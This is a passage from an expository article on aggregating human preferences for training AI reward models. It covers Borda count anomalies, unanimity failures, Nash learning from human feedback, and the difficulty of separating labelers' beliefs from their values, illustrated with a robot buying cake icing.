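The paraphrase puts Y ahead of X, although most labelers prefer X and nobody has changed their mind about either. This breaks Arrow's second condition. The problem matters in practice because language models produce many wordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents, so that near-copies share one weight. If Z and its paraphrase count half each, X is ahead again. To use this fix, someone has to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

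Before fitting scores, some developers replace all the labels for a pair with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority. X wins under that rule with or without the paraphrase.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda count always respects unanimity, meaning that if every labeler prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Real reward models can violate unanimity because they calculate scores from an answer's features instead of setting each answer's score separately.

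*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this happens with a single labeler and three answers. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. Two of the three comparisons are between answers that differ a lot in the first feature, and the third is between two answers that are very close together. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and so gets the third comparison wrong. With several labelers, disagreements can limit the weights in much the same way, and the model may then reverse a preference they all share.

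More flexible models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. Better data may help more. In an idealised setting where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount, a reward that is a weighted sum of features respects unanimity again, but it can still contradict a majority whose preferences form a consistent ranking.

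### What the replacements guarantee

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no scores. (The name refers to Nash's work on equilibrium in games, not to the bargaining solution.) It trains a model whose answers no rival model could beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example with the paraphrase, the model always gives answer X, because X beats every other answer by majority. If preferences form a cycle, as with the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the model gives each answer a third of the time. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change how often the model gives the other answers, but adding near-copies can.

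Halpern and colleagues compare the two methods by the worst-case ratio of the best possible total welfare to the total each method achieves. Each labeler's values run from 0 to 1, and η measures how reliably labelers choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the ratio for a model that fully maximises the Bradley–Terry reward is at least about η and may be as high as a multiple of η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each labeler can guarantee a lower ratio. The guarantees weaken as labelers become more reliable because someone who always picks the better answer gives no hint of how much better it is.

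If each labeler makes only one comparison, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposite preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per labeler are enough to work out how preferences are distributed, so developers can aim for a fair result as well as high total welfare.

### Comparisons that mix beliefs with values

None of these methods collects labelers' beliefs, yet people judge an answer partly by the consequences they expect. For example, the maker of the robot that has to buy icing before it sees the cake might ask many people to compare red, white and green icing. Like Alice and Bob, they all value a matching icing at 10, white at 4 and a mismatch at 0. But 60% of them are 90% sure that the cake is red, as Alice was, and the other 40% are 90% sure that it is green, as Bob was. Alice's group therefore values red icing at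 9, white at 4 and green at 1, while Bob's group values green at 9, white at 4 and red at 1.

In a second hypothetical population, everyone thinks the two colours are equally likely and nobody cares whether the icing matches. Sixty percent simply like red icing, and value it at 9, white at 4 and green at 1. The other 40% have the opposite tastes.

| Population | Before anyone sees the cake | If the cake turns out to be green |
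|---|---|---|
| same values, different beliefs | 60% rank red, white, green; 40% the reverse | everyone ranks green, white, red |
| same beliefs, different tastes | 60% rank red, white, green; 40% the reverse | 60% rank red, white, green; 40% the reverse |

Both populations give the same answers, so the reward model learns the same scores from them and ranks red icing first. Those scores don't change when the cake turns out to be green. Most of the second population still wants red icing, but it is now the last choice of everyone in the first. Letting the robot see the cake would not help, because the comparisons don't show whether the colour matters. Asking each person for more comparisons of the three icings, or measuring how strongly they feel, would not help either, since the expected values are the same in both populations.

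Beliefs affect the comparisons real people make. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but could be disastrous if it won't. The researchers primed human labelers with different beliefs about what an agent could do, which significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, training usually worked best when labelers' beliefs were close to an ideal that reflected the agent's real abilities.

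A model can sometimes separate people's beliefs from their values. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a path that goes left. If we assume the person understands the grid, we will conclude that they value being on the left. Marklund and Van Roy score each path by the rewards along it plus the person's estimate of what will follow, and learn these two parts separately. They prove that this recovers the person's goal even if the person's beliefs are false, provided the person expects each path to have only temporary effects. But the method needs paths that show some of what people value, and the icing comparisons show only a purchase, with everything people care about coming later.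 The method also assumes that a step's reward doesn't depend on facts the path leaves hidden, which is a form of state-independence.

### Why more choices are not enough

The robot's maker could tell the two populations apart by offering options that depend on the cake's color. Alice's group would much rather have "red icing if the cake is red, white if it is green" (worth 9.4 to them) than "white if it is red, red if it is green" (worth 3.6). The people who simply like red icing would be indifferent, since both options are worth 6.5 to them.

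A third population would defeat this test as well. They think red and green equally likely, but most of them care nine times as much about the icing on a red cake as about the icing on a green one. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general formula. If a person's choices fit the belief *p* and the utilities *u<sub>s</sub>* in each state *s*, they fit any other belief *q* that rules out no state equally well, once we rescale the utilities to

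$$\tilde u_s=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u_s.$$

If a group's probabilities change and its utilities are rescaled to compensate, probability times utility stays the same in each state, so every contingent option keeps its expected value. For Alice's group, lowering the probability of a red cake from 90% to 50% means multiplying the utilities on a red cake by 1.8 and those on a green cake by 0.2. Matching icing is then worth 18 on a red cake and 2 on a green one, instead of 10 on each. The group's choices between policies stay the same, so they can't reveal the change. Economists usually select one version by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the axioms about choice do not imply this assumption, and it has no behavioural content.

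Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) illustrates the problem with Mr. Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and an observer tries to infer this from his bets. If her death would make him more cautious with money, his bets would be inconsistent, which would at least warn the observer. But if her death would only halve his enjoyment of money, his bets would be consistent and the observer would infer a two-thirds chance of survival. If he would not care about money at all after her death, the observer would infer that she was certain to live.

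Alice and Bob would rank every policy in the colour bet exactly as they do now if both thought the colours equally likely but each cared nine times as much about cake of the colour they now expect as about cake of the other colour. The contingent policy would then no longer be a bet, because it would give each of them the cake they care about more, and it would pass the no-betting criterion at their shared belief. So a planner who wants to overrule spurious unanimity can't recognise it from choices alone.

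### Aggregating whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines people's views of whole policies instead of separate answers. It represents each policy as a point that records how often the system takes each action in each situation, and all the possible points form a solid shape. A policy's place in a person's ranking can then be measured by volume, for example as the share of the shape made up of policies the person likes less. This lets designers apply the Borda count, approval voting and rules that protect minorities to infinitely many policies.

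The people in this model have different values but the same beliefs about how the world works, whereas Alice and Bob have different beliefs. Alice expects the contingent policy to give her the whole cake 90% of the time, and Bob expects it to give her the whole cake 10% of the time. The same policy is therefore one point under her beliefs and another under his, so the volumes are no longer those of a single shape.

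Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose work on voting rules for labelers came up earlier, summarise a model by its *impact*. For each question *z* that people will ask, let α<sub>z</sub> be the difference in features between two possible answers, and *t<sub>z</sub>* the model's probability of giving the first one. The impact is the average

$$\psi=\operatorname{average}_z\;\big(t_z-\tfrac12\big)\,\alpha_z.$$

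A person's welfare, relative to a model that answers at random, is then the sum of these feature differences, weighted by how much the person values each one. Because this is a weighted sum, designers can maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The solution gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below that minimum. In tests on comparisons of AI responses, these guarantees protected the people whom other methods had harmed, but lowered average welfare.

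The method assumes that there is one correct forecast of which questions people will ask, and that the designer knows it. If Alice and Bob expected different questions, they would calculate different impacts for the same model. The method also infers people's values from their choices, so the inferred values reflect any beliefs behind those choices. A guaranteed minimum therefore applies to the value people expected when they answered, and they may receive less. In the first icing population, red icing appears to be worth 9 to Alice's group, well above a minimum of, say, 5, but they get 0 if the cake turns out to be green.

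### Choosing a voting rule when nobody knows who will win

Principals might also agree only on a voting rule now, then vote on each question as it comes up. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, people choose a rule for future yes-or-no questions without knowing how opinions will divide. A rule is *robust* if, however opinions are distributed, at least one person gets their way more than half the time. If a rule fails this test for some distribution, reversing all its decisions would be at least as good for everyone under that distribution.

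A two-thirds rule is not robust. Suppose that exactly five of nine people favour each proposal, and that each person is equally likely to be among the five. No proposal passes, so each person gets their way only 4/9 of the time, compared with 5/9 under simple majority. The robust rules are the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie.

This helps large groups more than it helps Alice and Bob. With two voters, the only way to avoid ties is to give one more weight, and that person then wins every disagreement. Alice and Bob could instead keep equal votes and leave things as they are when they disagree, which meets a slightly weaker standard. They could also let an outsider break ties.

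The test judges the rule under each possible distribution of opinions, using the same distribution for everybody. If we instead used each person's own belief, only dictatorship would pass. Under any other rule, each person loses in some situation and could be certain that this situation will occur. If everyone were certain of their own worst case, nobody would expect to get their way, so the rule would fail. The test therefore works when we don't know which belief is right, but not when it has to account for everyone's different beliefs at once.

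### Asking for forecasts and values separately

The robot's maker could separate the first two icing populations by asking each person how likely the cake is to be red, which icing they would want on a red cake, and which they would want on a green one. People in the first population would differ only in their forecasts, and people in the second only in their preferences. The robot could then respond correctly once it saw the cake. Its maker would also learn that letting the robot look at the cake before shopping would please everyone in the first population and make no difference to the second.

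These questions would not fully separate the first population from the third, which agrees with it about the best icing for each cake. The forecasts would differ, but to check them against people's values, the maker would have to ask for comparisons across colours, such as matching icing on a red cake against matching icing on a green one. People never face that choice, because they don't choose the colour of the cake. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences of this kind, which choices don't reveal. Some economists have instead studied people who can influence the event in question, but *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that a solution doesn't require such influence.

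Tsakas found a way to use real bets. Suppose a paralysed man may recover, and his wife would value money more if he did. He is in a trial that gives him an even chance of getting a drug or a placebo, and she doesn't care which he got once she knows whether he has recovered. Bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't, therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug in each case. Say her answers are 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Weighted by her probability of recovery, these must average to 50%, so that probability is 25% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%). By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo and 40% on the drug. Negotiators could do the same if they found a side question that was related to the disputed fact and that nobody cared about for its own sake.

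Asking labelers separately about their forecasts and their values would give developers options that ordinary comparisons don't. Developers could pool the forecasts, replace them with better ones or let people bet on them. They could also test whether an agreement depends on contradictory beliefs. They would still have to combine the values, so Arrow's theorem and the problems of the Borda count would remain. Labelers might also misreport their forecasts to influence the result. And a model's millions of answers involve far too many facts to ask labelers about each one, so developers would have to concentrate on disputed facts that are likely to change which answer people prefer.
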